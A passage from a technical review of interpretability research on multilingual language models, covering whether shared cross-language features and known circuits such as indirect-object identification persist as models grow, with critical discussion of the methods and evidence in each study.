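### Dimensions and parameters

The theorem guarantees that a good arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. For example, Howe and Wingate's models kept copies of English separate even though a shared solution fitted in the same network.

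Adding languages can also require many more parameters, even when it requires few extra dimensions. Suppose each language has 10,000 words and a model stores an embedding of 768 values for each word. One language takes 7.7 million parameters. With 100 languages, each embedding needs only 15 more values, but the model stores a million embeddings, which take 783 million parameters. A model could need far fewer parameters if it built each embedding from a shared concept part and a language part, but it would still have to store which concept each of the million words expresses. The amount of that information grows in proportion to the number of languages, as does the number of facts that appear in only one language.

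The logarithm therefore doesn't conflict with the power law in ATLAS, which relates loss to parameters. Bafna and colleagues also assume that all languages have the same concepts, related in the same ways, and acknowledge that concepts specific to one language would need more dimensions.

### Three ways to run short of capacity

If a shared embedding space needs few dimensions, a multilingual model's disadvantage should come mainly from something other than a lack of dimensions. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (Trott and Rivière, 2026) compared three possible sources of the disadvantage in 24 public models (ten English, ten Spanish and four multilingual). The models have 5 million to 560 million parameters and come from the BERT, DistilBERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families.

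Trott and Rivière tested how well the models separate the meanings of an ambiguous word. "Lamb", for example, is food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". They used 672 English and 812 Spanish sentence pairs for which people had rated how related the word's two uses were. For each layer, they measured the distance between the model's internal states for the word in the two sentences, then calculated R², the share of the variation in human ratings that this distance explains.

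After adjustment for model size, layer and language, R² was 0.16 lower in the multilingual models than in the monolingual ones. At each model's best layer, the gap was 0.22. The adjustment for size may exaggerate the gap, because multilingual models have larger vocabularies, which add parameters. Multilingual BERT has 178 million parameters and the English version about 109 million, though their layers are the same size. Based on the study's estimate of how much size helps, the extra parameters would explain less than half of the gap.

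Trott and Rivière then looked for signs of limited capacity in three places:

- Representation space: the internal states within a sentence were less spread out in multilingual models, by 0.02 on their measure, especially in later layers.
- Attention: multilingual models directed less attention from the ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, but only in Spanish.
- Vocabulary: multilingual tokenizers cut the ambiguous word into 0.23 more tokens on average, and the word that settles its meaning into 0.43 more.

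Together, these measures explained the penalty so well that knowing whether a model was multilingual added nothing useful. Vocabulary and attention each predicted performance far better than spread did. But more attention went with worse performance, the opposite of what a shortage of attention would produce.

Multiplying each estimated difference by its estimated effect gives a rough estimate of its contribution. The extra tokens account for 0.23 × 0.58 = 0.13 of the lost R², and the reduced spread for 0.02 × 1.2 = 0.02. Vocabulary would then explain most of the penalty, which fits the gain that Conneau and colleagues got from a larger vocabulary. Representation space, the only one of the three factors that the theorem concerns, would explain very little.

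This evidence is correlational, as Trott and Rivière stress. Splitting words into more tokens might itself reduce spread or change attention, and an unmeasured difference in training could cause all three. They studied only four multilingual models, none of them recent, so they also can't tell whether the penalty shrinks as models grow.

### What a proof adds to small experiments

The theorem holds for spaces of any dimension, so it settles one question about size that experiments on small models leave open. If a model with 768 or more dimensions gets worse when it learns 100 languages, the cause is unlikely to be too few dimensions to tell the languages apart. Too little text, a crowded vocabulary or a failure of training is more likely.

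But the good arrangement exists in both small and large models, so we can't use the theorem to predict whether the curse will fade, persist or grow with model size. Only experiments can settle that, and Bafna and colleagues leave the question to future work.

The theorem suggests how findings from very small models could fail to hold for larger ones. Marking 100 languages takes nearly a quarter of a 64-value embedding but less than half a percent of one with 4,096 values. Crowding could therefore occur in the narrowest models but disappear in wider ones. Training models of several widths on the same amount of text per language would test this.

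## Shared features in models of different sizes

By examining the internals of trained models, researchers have found features shared between languages in models with 178 million to 27 billion parameters. When Anthropic compared two of its own models, the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in the larger one. Dufter and Schütze's capacity hypothesis predicts the opposite. But each research group defines and counts features differently, and some of the counts depend on the settings of the tool used to find the features as well as on the size of the model.

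### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead described a model's work in terms of features, which are usually easier to name. To do this they used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate the step after attention in all the layers at once.

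For each token, the transcoder takes the list of values h that enters the second step in layer ℓ and calculates how active each of its features is:

z_ℓ = max(0, W_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Negative results become 0, which means that the feature is off. The transcoder then adds up what the active features contribute to the output of the second step in layer m:

estimated output in layer m = Σ D_ℓ→m·z_ℓ + c_m, summed over layer m and all earlier layers

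The transcoder learns the values of W, D, b and c. It is called "cross-layer" because of the sum over earlier layers. Suppose the idea of a season matters from layer 4 to layer 9. A tool that treated each layer separately would find six features for it, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature in layer 4 that contributes to all six layers.

The transcoder is trained to make accurate estimates while using few features at a time. Harrasse and colleagues gave it 24,576 features in each layer, 32 for every value in the model's lists. They stopped training once about ten features were active at a time and the estimates captured at least 70 percent of the variation in the real outputs, so the features may not account for a good part of what the layers do. The transcoder has about 1.5 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as the model it describes, because it has a separate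 table of weights for each combination of a layer that a feature reads from and a layer it writes to. A 12-layer model has 78 of these combinations.

### The multilingual score

That model has the GPT-2 design and 178 million parameters. Harrasse and colleagues trained four versions on text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 90, 70, 50 or 20 percent of the text and the rest divided equally among the other four languages. They trained a fifth version on only those four languages. They trained each version on about 3.6 billion tokens, the usual 20 per parameter.

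For each feature, they took the 100 text samples in which it was most active and counted how many were in each language. If p is the share of samples in one language, the multilingual score is:

score = −Σ p·ln p / ln 5, summed over the five languages

| Where the 100 samples come from | Score |
| --- | --- |
| All French | 0 |
| 50 French, 50 German | 0.43 |
| 60 French, 10 in each other language | 0.76 |
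| 20 in each language | 1 |

They then averaged the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that were active more often. The average was fairly low in the early layers, rose sharply in the middle and fell again toward the output. The share of English in the training data made little difference to this pattern. Even the version trained without English showed it, with a peak around layers 5 and 6. Other researchers have suggested that multilingual models translate their input into English internally. A model trained without English can't do that, so the middle layers can share features across languages without going through English.

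The score counts the languages in which a feature is active without checking that the feature responds to the same content in each, so a feature for digits would score close to 1 in any multilingual model. Harrasse and colleagues found a related problem in the first layers, where a feature that mostly responds to one token may also respond to unrelated tokens in other languages. This raises the feature's score over a large sample of text, so they prefer to use the 100 strongest samples.

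Their better evidence comes from tracing which features contributed to particular predictions. For "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four" and its translations, the groups of features in the middle layers were multilingual, while most groups near the input and output belonged to one language. These examples concern content, but they are less systematic than the scores because researchers chose the prompts and grouped the features by hand.

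In the late layers, a few features were active on at least half of the tokens in their language. When the researchers switched these off and added the corresponding features of another language, the word in that language moved well up the model's list of predictions, though getting exactly the right word usually took further adjustments. The model therefore seems to do much of its work on content in shared features and to choose the output language near the end.

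The paper reports that between 77 and 89 percent of the features specific to one language are also specific to another, but these figures are best left aside. The paper defines a feature as specific to a language if at least half of the samples that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its samples were split exactly evenly between them, so overlaps this high can't come from the stated definition.

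### Four-layer models trained on children's stories

Harrasse and colleagues also trained smaller models, with four layers and 68.5 million parameters, on translations of TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. They claim in an appendix that "the organization of multilingual circuits is a stable property" that persists in these models. Their evidence there is a set of loss curves showing that the models predict unseen text well in all five languages. But loss curves can't show how a model is organized inside, since a model with enough capacity could predict just as well if it processed each language separately.

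The transcoder results in the main text contradict the appendix. In the four-layer model, the score was similar in every layer, with no rise in the middle. The paper concludes that the pattern may need a minimum model size.

Size is only one possible reason. The smaller models have a third as many layers, and the first and last make up half of the network, which leaves few middle layers for languages to share. They also learned from translated stories instead of web text. The paper lists 768 values per token for both designs, but the smaller models must be narrower, because an embedding table of that width for this vocabulary would have 92 million parameters, more than the whole model. K and colleagues found that the number of layers mattered more for cross-lingual transfer than the number of parameters. Training a 12-layer model with 68.5 million parameters on the same stories would test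 whether the same is true here.

The small model lacks a division of labour between its layers, but its flat score doesn't mean that it keeps the languages separate. Complete separation would give scores near 0 in every layer, and the paper reports only that the layers resemble each other.

Harrasse and colleagues also found the rise in the middle layers of their largest model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. Its score also jumped in the last layer, which they think is a side effect of training the transcoder. Because of limited memory, they gave this transcoder only about 4 features per value instead of 32. The middle-layer rise is thus missing in their smallest model and present in the two larger ones, but the differences between the transcoders make it hard to say whether the 1-billion-parameter model shares more than the 178-million-parameter one.

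### Concept neurons in two BLOOM models

The two BLOOM models that Riemenschneider and Frank followed through training allow a better-controlled comparison, since both learned from the same multilingual text.

To find neurons that respond to a concept, Riemenschneider and Frank chose 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy". For each one, they collected English sentences that contained it and 1,000 that did not, then machine-translated them into the models' other languages. They scored every neuron on how well its activity separated the two groups, and kept the 500 highest-scoring neurons for each concept in each language.

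In the smaller model, which has 560 million parameters, any two languages had about a sixth of their 500 neurons in common, or roughly 83. The model has around 100,000 neurons of this kind, so two random sets of 500 would share two or three. Some neurons may respond to many concepts, which would also raise the overlap, so the overlap between different concepts would be a stricter baseline than chance. Most of the shared neurons were in layers 10 to 17 of 24, again in the middle.

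They also tested whether these neurons affect what the model writes. They took the 500 neurons for "earthquake" found with Spanish sentences, held them at their usual values for that concept, and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model wrote about earthquakes mostly in Spanish. After 400,000 steps, it still wrote about earthquakes but mostly in English, so the neurons were no longer tied to the language used to find them.

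Riemenschneider and Frank report the same trends in the 7.1-billion-parameter model, which they tested with 100 concepts. They show these results as graphs and don't compare the amount of sharing at the two sizes. Their measure would make this comparison difficult because the larger model has about five times as many neurons, so the best 500 are a much smaller share of the total. Using the best half percent of neurons in each model would be fairer.

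The larger model merged its representations of different languages even though it had 13 times as many parameters as the smaller one and was trained on the same text. If limited capacity caused the merging, the larger model should at least have merged them later, because it would take longer to run out of capacity. In the smaller model, nearly all the change came between steps 1,000 and 100,000. Comparing the two models after the same amount of text would directly test whether the larger one merged them later.

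### Gemma 3 at three sizes

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which are simpler relatives of transcoders. A sparse autoencoder breaks the internal state of a single layer into a small number of active features, drawn from a fixed set called a dictionary. Each layer's dictionary had 16,384 features.

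The test makes use of Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert one into the other letter by letter without losing anything, so a researcher can change the script and keep everything else the same. Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, and added paraphrases that native speakers had checked. For each pair of texts, the study compared the features active at the final token:

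overlap = (features active for both texts) / (features active for at least one)

At one of the middle layers of the largest model, a text activates about 22 features on average. If two texts with 22 features each share 12, the overlap is 12/32, or about 0.38. The table gives averages over all layers of the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Texts compared | Overlap |
| --- | --- |
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic script | 0.73 |
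| English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The English sentence and the Russian paraphrase share only their meaning, but their features overlapped three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. This overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Changing the script of a Serbian sentence replaced fewer features than rephrasing an English one.

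The smaller Gemma models showed the same general pattern, with more overlap between scripts than between languages, and far more between texts with the same meaning than between unrelated ones. Karne presents this as evidence that the findings hold at different sizes, but shows the overlap at each size only as curves. Karne doesn't claim that overlap increases or decreases with model size.

Differences in measured overlap can come from the feature dictionary rather than the model. When Karne repeated the analysis of the same 27-billion-parameter model with larger dictionaries of about 262,000 features, the overlap fell throughout the network. A larger dictionary can divide a broad feature into narrower ones, which are less likely to be active for both texts.

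Using 16,384 features for every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same number of features has to describe between four and five times as many values in the internal states of the largest Gemma model as in those of the smallest. The largest model's features may therefore be broader, which would make its languages look more alike. A check on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters and a different kind of dictionary, gave an overlap of 0.48 between the two Serbian scripts instead of 0.73. This result alone doesn't show whether Llama shares less between the scripts or has a finer dictionary.

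### Moving a concept into another language

Overlap shows that the same features are active, but not that the model uses them for the same purpose. To test how the model uses them, researchers can copy an internal state from one prompt into another and see what the model writes. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues did this in *When Meanings Meet* (2026) with EuroLLM, a European model with 1.7 billion parameters.

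The researchers gave the model words to translate, each after five example translations. While the model translated "molino", Spanish for mill, into English, they recorded its internal states at the end of "molino". They did the same for mill in other language pairs and averaged the results. Then they had the model translate "seelik", Estonian for skirt, into French, and replaced its states at the end of that word with the average. If the model writes "moulin", French for mill, the average contains the concept in a form that the model can express in French, even though none of the averaged prompts used French or Estonian.

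Körner and colleagues tried this with 256 noun pairs at 26 points in EuroLLM's training, with English, Russian and Chinese as output languages. For most language pairs, the model produced the inserted word about as accurately as it translated that word normally, or more accurately. This was true from early in training, so they conclude that the shared space forms early and then improves. How well a language connects to it depends on how much of the training text is in that language.

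This may be consistent with the BLOOM results, where features started out separate and merged later, because "early" refers to different amounts of training in the two studies. EuroLLM was trained on 4 trillion tokens, so if its 26 saved versions are evenly spaced, there is one about every 150 billion tokens. BLOOM's whole training run used about 350 billion tokens, and the merging was nearly complete within the first third. A similar merging in EuroLLM could have finished before the first saved version.

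A manual check showed that some of the accuracy gain after the replacement came from a change in how the model handled the task rather than from better translation. When translating from French, the unaltered model often copied a word that also exists in English. For example, it left "coin" unchanged, although the French word means "corner". It also translated "femme" as "woman" where the test expected "wife". Inserting an average from several languages can make the model translate instead of copying, or choose a different sense of a word.

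Körner and colleagues also ran experiments on Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, and OLMo 2, with 7 billion. Different organizations trained these models on different text, so the experiments can test whether the method works on models other than EuroLLM, but a difference from EuroLLM's results could not be attributed to size.

### More sharing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic reported in 2025 that shared circuitry increases with model size, after comparing Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model. The researchers took paragraphs on many subjects, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one, as in the Gemma study. They did the same for unrelated paragraphs.

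In both models, features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared between languages. Features were shared more often in Haiku, and the difference was most noticeable for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, which don't have an alphabet in common.

This is the clearest evidence against the idea that scarce capacity forces models to share features across languages, but it comes from only two models. Anthropic has not disclosed how many parameters either has, so we don't know how much larger Haiku is and can't turn "more than twice" into a rate of increase with size.

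Even a large difference in parameters would not settle whether the hypothesis is right, because the hypothesis is about a model's capacity relative to what it has to learn. Developers usually train larger commercial models on more text, so Haiku may have had no more parameters per training token than the smaller model. The result could therefore be consistent with a version of the hypothesis based on parameters per token.

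The two models could also differ in ways that have nothing to do with capacity:

- **Training text.** If Haiku read more Chinese, or more translated documents, it had more opportunity to match Chinese with English. A smaller model that reads Chinese poorly would fail to activate the right features, whatever room it had.
- **Number of languages.** A model that learns many languages has more to gain from sharing, and Haiku may have learned more of them.
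- **Dictionary size.** The Gemma results show that a larger dictionary can lower the overlap in an unchanged model. If Haiku's was the larger one, the true difference is greater than the measured one, and if it was smaller relative to the model, part of the difference may come from the tool.

The greater improvement for Chinese fits several of these explanations. A larger model may be better at finding correspondences between languages that are not visible in the spelling, or it may just be better at Chinese.

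The other comparisons of size control for some of this but measure less.

| | Parameters | What differs besides size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harrasse and colleagues | 68.5 million, 178 million, 1 billion | layers, text, dictionary | shared middle in the two larger models only |
| Riemenschneider and Frank | 560 million, 7.1 billion | number of concepts tested | languages merge in both |
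| Karne | 1, 12 and 27 billion | features relative to the model's width | same general picture at each size |
| Anthropic | undisclosed | undisclosed | more sharing in the larger model |

None of these studies found less sharing in a larger model. This agrees with K and colleagues' finding that larger models transferred no worse than small ones, and it makes limited capacity an unlikely main reason for large models to share features across languages. It is still unknown how fast sharing increases with size, or whether it increases at all when the training text is the same. A proper test would train models of several sizes on identical text, increase dictionary size with model size, and subtract the overlap between unrelated texts. The subtraction matters because a third of the overlap in Gemma 3 also appeared between unrelated sentences.

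### When a shared feature misses a language

Similarity scores can be high even between two models that share no parameters. Comparing active features avoids this problem because a feature in a single dictionary is the same direction in the same model, whichever language activates it. However, a feature that two languages share may still fail in a third language.

Karne selected features of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model that were active for both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and whose automatically written labels described content, such as "musical instruments". Karne then counted how often these features were inactive for other versions of the same sentence.

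| Layer (of 62) | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Most features carried over to Serbian. They were inactive on unrelated sentences 77 to 96 percent of the time. But failures increased toward the output and were more common in Cyrillic, although the two Serbian versions differ only in their letters. Karne suggests that this follows the amount of training text, since Cyrillic Serbian is probably the rarest of these forms on the web. The smaller Gemma models showed the same order, so the weakness is not limited to small models.

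The comparison with English and Russian somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the features were chosen for being active in those two languages. The comparison between the two scripts doesn't have that bias. Karne also examined 60 of the failures by hand and found the labelled concept in only 58 percent of the sentences. In the others, the feature had responded in English and Russian to something its label didn't describe. Counting shared features is therefore safer than counting shared concepts, at least when the concept names come from automatic labels.

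### Shared features without shared performance

Even when features are shared, a model may do worse in one language than in another. In Harrasse and colleagues' study, the model trained on equal shares of all five languages had multilingual features in its middle layers for Arabic too, yet it failed to complete the Arabic version of "Football, cycling, baseball are all" with the right category. When the researchers strengthened the relevant features, it gave the correct answer.

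They attribute much of this to the tokenizer. It was trained on equal amounts of each language, but it splits Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English. By their count, 89 percent of the Arabic tokens are fragments with no meaning, compared with 58 percent in English. They argue that the first few layers have to reassemble the words, which leaves the shared features with a weaker signal. The explanation is plausible, but the repair is only moderate evidence for it. The researchers tried a range of strengths, up to 30, and kept the ones that worked best. The result shows that the features can produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that weak activation caused the original problem.

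Results from further training support the same conclusion. When the model was trained further on only one language (Arabic, German or Chinese), its features changed most in the late layers. The model seems to have improved mainly at turning shared content into that language.

In the smaller BLOOM model, Riemenschneider and Frank saw an extreme case of the same difficulty. Neurons they had found with Swahili sentences did not make the model write much Swahili at any point in training. Neurons can thus respond to a concept in Swahili text without making the model likely to express it in Swahili.

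These results help reconcile the shared features in large models with Gaber and colleagues' finding that facts hardly transferred between English and Arabic, even at 7 billion parameters. A bilingual model could use the same features for "spice" and "celery" in both languages and still fail to answer in English that Arqous, an invented spice described only in its Arabic training text, comes from celery. To do so, it would also have to connect the name's English spelling to what it learned under the Arabic spelling. The feature studies used common words and ordinary sentences, which appear many times in training text in every major language, whereas the invented facts did not. Measuring feature overlap in the same models that learned the invented facts would show whether facts transfer better where more features are shared.

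## Circuits found in small models and looked for in larger ones

A circuit shows how parts of a model combine to produce a prediction, whereas a list of shared features shows only which parts are active in two languages. Researchers found most known circuits by studying small models, hoping to recognise them in larger ones. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an English model with 117 million parameters, and other researchers have since looked for it in models of other sizes and in Chinese.

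### One sentence in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". This task, called indirect object identification, can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3 percent of such sentences.

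They measured this preference by the difference between the two names' logits. A logit is the score a model gives a token before it turns all the scores into probabilities, and a difference of d makes one token e^d times as probable as another. The average difference was 3.56, so "Mary" was typically about 35 times as probable as "John".

To find the attention heads responsible, they used path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the direct route from that head to the prediction. If the logit difference fell sharply, the head had supplied information that the prediction depended on. After finding the heads that affect the prediction directly, they repeated the test to find the heads that affect those, working backwards through the model.

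The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

| Kind of head | Active at | What it does in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous token | "went" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | attends to the first "John" and records its position |
| Induction | second "John" | attends to "went" and also records where the first "John" was |
| S-inhibition | final "to" | reads these records and steers the name movers away from "John" |
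| Name mover | final "to" | attends to "Mary" and raises its probability |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | lowers the probability of names it attends to |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | takes over if the name movers are switched off |

In this circuit, later heads use the output of the induction heads as a marker of position. In the usual induction circuit, the induction heads would instead raise the probability of "went" after the second "John". Finding a familiar kind of head in a new model is therefore not enough to show what the head does there.

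When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the model kept 87 percent of its logit difference. Their description of the circuit also helped them find that repeating both names made the model choose the wrong one 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. But the description is incomplete. Switching off all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over their role. A search also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

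### The circuit in GPT-2 medium

Wang and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, which has roughly three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Again, only a few heads directly affected the prediction, but not all of them attended to the two names, which suggested that the larger model did something more complex.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, carried out the full analysis on GPT-2 medium and found every part of the circuit there. The main difference was in a negative mover head. The negative heads in GPT-2 small attend to all the names and work against the right answer, while the one in GPT-2 medium attends only to the second "John" and helps by making that name less probable. The GPT-2 medium head was also the most important single head for the logit difference.

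The prompt in the second task lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one. GPT-2 medium answered correctly 49.6 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from picking one of the three colours at random. Of the 32 heads that were most important across the two tasks, 25 served both. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover mattered only in the name task. In the colour task, three other heads filled the role of the inhibition heads by passing on which object the question was about.

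The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but their signal was spread over all the colours and did not help the model choose. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit worked as it does for names, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. Later heads also changed as expected from the name circuit. This is good evidence that the circuit, first described in the smaller model, is a real mechanism in the larger one. However, the evidence covers only a threefold increase in size within one family of models.

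### Chinchilla at 70 billion parameters

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the methods still work on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times as large as GPT-2 small. They studied how the model gets from the right answer to its letter in exam questions with four answers labelled A to D, rather than looking for the name circuit.

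Lieberum and colleagues could not have found this multiple-choice circuit in a smaller Chinchilla model. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26 percent of the time, about as often as chance, and reached 32 percent when scored on the text of the answers instead. The largest model chose the right letter 68 percent of the time. The researchers think the ability appears only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because it needs a large network. A small model trained on more such questions might therefore learn it.

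The methods carried over well. Out of 5,120 heads and 80 feed-forward blocks (the part of each layer that follows attention), 32 heads and 13 blocks supplied 80 percent of the direct support for the right letter. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these 45 components with outputs from another question, the model mostly gave the other question's answer. They also found heads, which they called content gatherers, that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues borrowed the name for the three heads in GPT-2 medium that identify the object in the colour task. A role first described in a model with 70 billion parameters was therefore also found in one about 200 times smaller.

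Establishing what information the heads use was harder. At the end of the prompt, a group of "correct letter" heads attends to the right letter and raises its probability. A head sets its attention by comparing a query, a set of numbers computed at the current token, with a key at each earlier token. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without loss, and guessed that they encode a position in a list, such as "third item".

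Part of the code is specific to the usual letters A to D. When random capital letters replaced them, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. Changing the punctuation between the answers did no harm. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The explanation may be incomplete for reasons that have little to do with model size. Lieberum and colleagues note that studies of small models usually trace which components pass information to each other, but test less closely what that information is. Their own study also leaves out how the model knows the answer, and uses only six subjects in which it does well.

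### Stable algorithms and changing heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, using the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. They mapped circuits throughout training in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured only task performance in larger models of up to 12 billion. The four tasks were identifying an indirect object, choosing a pronoun that matches the gender of a name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a year so that a war ends after it began.

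Path patching every possible connection would have been too slow, so they used an approximation that scores all the connections at once, then searched for the smallest set that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

In most models, induction heads appeared after about 2 billion training tokens, and name movers after 2 to 8 billion. Individual heads did not always keep the same function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began acting as a name mover at 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. The model's performance stayed stable as other heads took over that function.

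Tigges and colleagues measured how much of each model's performance on the indirect-object task depended on each step of the algorithm. The share was generally above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the final step, which copies the right name and suppresses the wrong one. It stayed stable once the circuit had formed, in all the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The circuits differed slightly between sizes; for instance, the one in the 160-million-parameter model lacked the duplicate token heads found in the larger models.

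The negative heads hurt GPT-2 small but help GPT-2 medium. Similar heads in Pythia help by suppressing the repeated name, even in the 160-million-parameter model, which is close to GPT-2 small in size. So these heads can be useful in a small model, and the difference between the two GPT-2 models may have a cause other than size.

Circuits in larger models tended to have more components. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.90 for years, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verbs, and 0.60 for pronouns. Pythia has only six sizes in this range, so only the 0.90 correlation would be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A larger circuit may not be a larger share of the model, since the smallest Pythia model here has 48 attention heads and the 2.8-billion-parameter one has 1,024.

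Tigges and colleagues conclude that we can sometimes learn about larger models from small ones, but they limit this conclusion to simple tasks and one model family. The limit on tasks matters more. To compare sizes, they needed tasks that small models can do, which ruled out the task that Chinchilla's letter circuit performs. A harder task may also allow several algorithms.

### Attention design or model size

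*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of a model's attention heads affects how hard the model is to analyse more than its size does. Larger models should still be harder to analyse if their circuits grow with them. In standard attention, each head has its own queries, keys and values, where the values are the information the head passes on. In grouped query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory.

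The study compares three Pythia models, which use the standard design, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. It counts how many heads must be removed, starting with the most important, before a model loses 80 percent of its performance. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. The last column uses only the facts that all three models in a family recalled correctly.

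| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated sequences | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 160 million | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Size is clearly a poor predictor of these numbers. The difference between the families is large, but it could have causes other than grouping. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training text, tokenizer and training method, and that only matched models, trained with and without grouping, could isolate the effect of grouping. The prompts for facts also differed, since Pythia was given sentences to complete and Qwen was given questions.

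One removal may also affect more heads in Qwen. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the 28 heads in each layer share four sets of keys and values, so seven heads depend on each set. Venkatesh attributes the concentration to this sharing, because removing one set of values affects every head that uses it. But six such removals could then disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 whose removal broke the largest Pythia model.

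In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts was in the first layer, where damage changes the input to every later layer. Removing heads elsewhere did little harm, which Venkatesh takes as evidence that the effect is specific to the circuit. It would be more convincing to show that the model still predicts ordinary text well without the first-layer head. (For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the paper's text also gives eight removals where its table gives one.)

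These counts are compatible with the growing circuits that Tigges and colleagues found. Tigges and colleagues counted the components needed to keep a model's performance, while Venkatesh counted the removals needed to destroy it. A large circuit can fail after one removal if everything passes through a single head.

Two studies disagree more sharply about the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Venkatesh tested it on random tokens and found no working induction circuit, while Tigges and colleagues used sentences with names and found induction heads in its indirect-object circuit. Whether researchers find a mechanism in a small model can therefore depend on the test.

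### Verb endings in 29 languages

All these studies used English. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, looked for the heads that make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages. Their six main models, from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, have 3 to 9 billion parameters.

Each prompt asks for the present tense of a verb and ends with a pronoun. In Spanish, the verb "meter" becomes "meto" after "yo" (I) and "metes" after "tú" (you), and the tokenizer splits these forms so that only the last token differs. Gidi and colleagues ran the model on the "tú" prompt, inserted one head's output from the "yo" prompt, and measured how far the model's preference moved toward "meto":

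recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the logit of the "yo" ending minus that of the "tú" ending. Suppose this value is 4 on the "yo" prompt (clean), −2 on the "tú" prompt (corrupted) and 1 after inserting the head's output (patched). The recovery is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5, so this head accounts for half of the gap between the two prompts.

Repeating this for every head gives a map of the important heads in each language. The researchers compared these maps across languages within the same model. Among languages whose verbs change with the subject, the average correlation was 0.59. The correlation varied widely between pairs of languages, but the average was at least 0.50 for every change of person or number they tested.

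Languages where the verb stays the same, such as Chinese and Swedish, resembled the others much less on a broader measure that also works for them. English falls in between. In all six models, its map was closer to those of the inflecting languages when the verb took an "-s", as in "speaks", than when it did not. The models therefore seem to share heads where languages require the same operation, an explanation that fits the results better than a simple division between English and all other languages.

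Gidi and colleagues tested the effect of size in 12 models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, using a smaller set of languages. Similarity rose with size in some families but levelled off or changed little in others. Instruction tuning, further training that makes a model follow requests, had no consistent effect either. The clearest change came during the training of a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, when similarity tended to increase, much as Riemenschneider and Frank found for concept neurons.

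These results cover only verbs that a model's tokenizer splits neatly and that the model conjugates correctly. A weak model could appear to share as much as a strong one because the verbs it gets wrong are left out.

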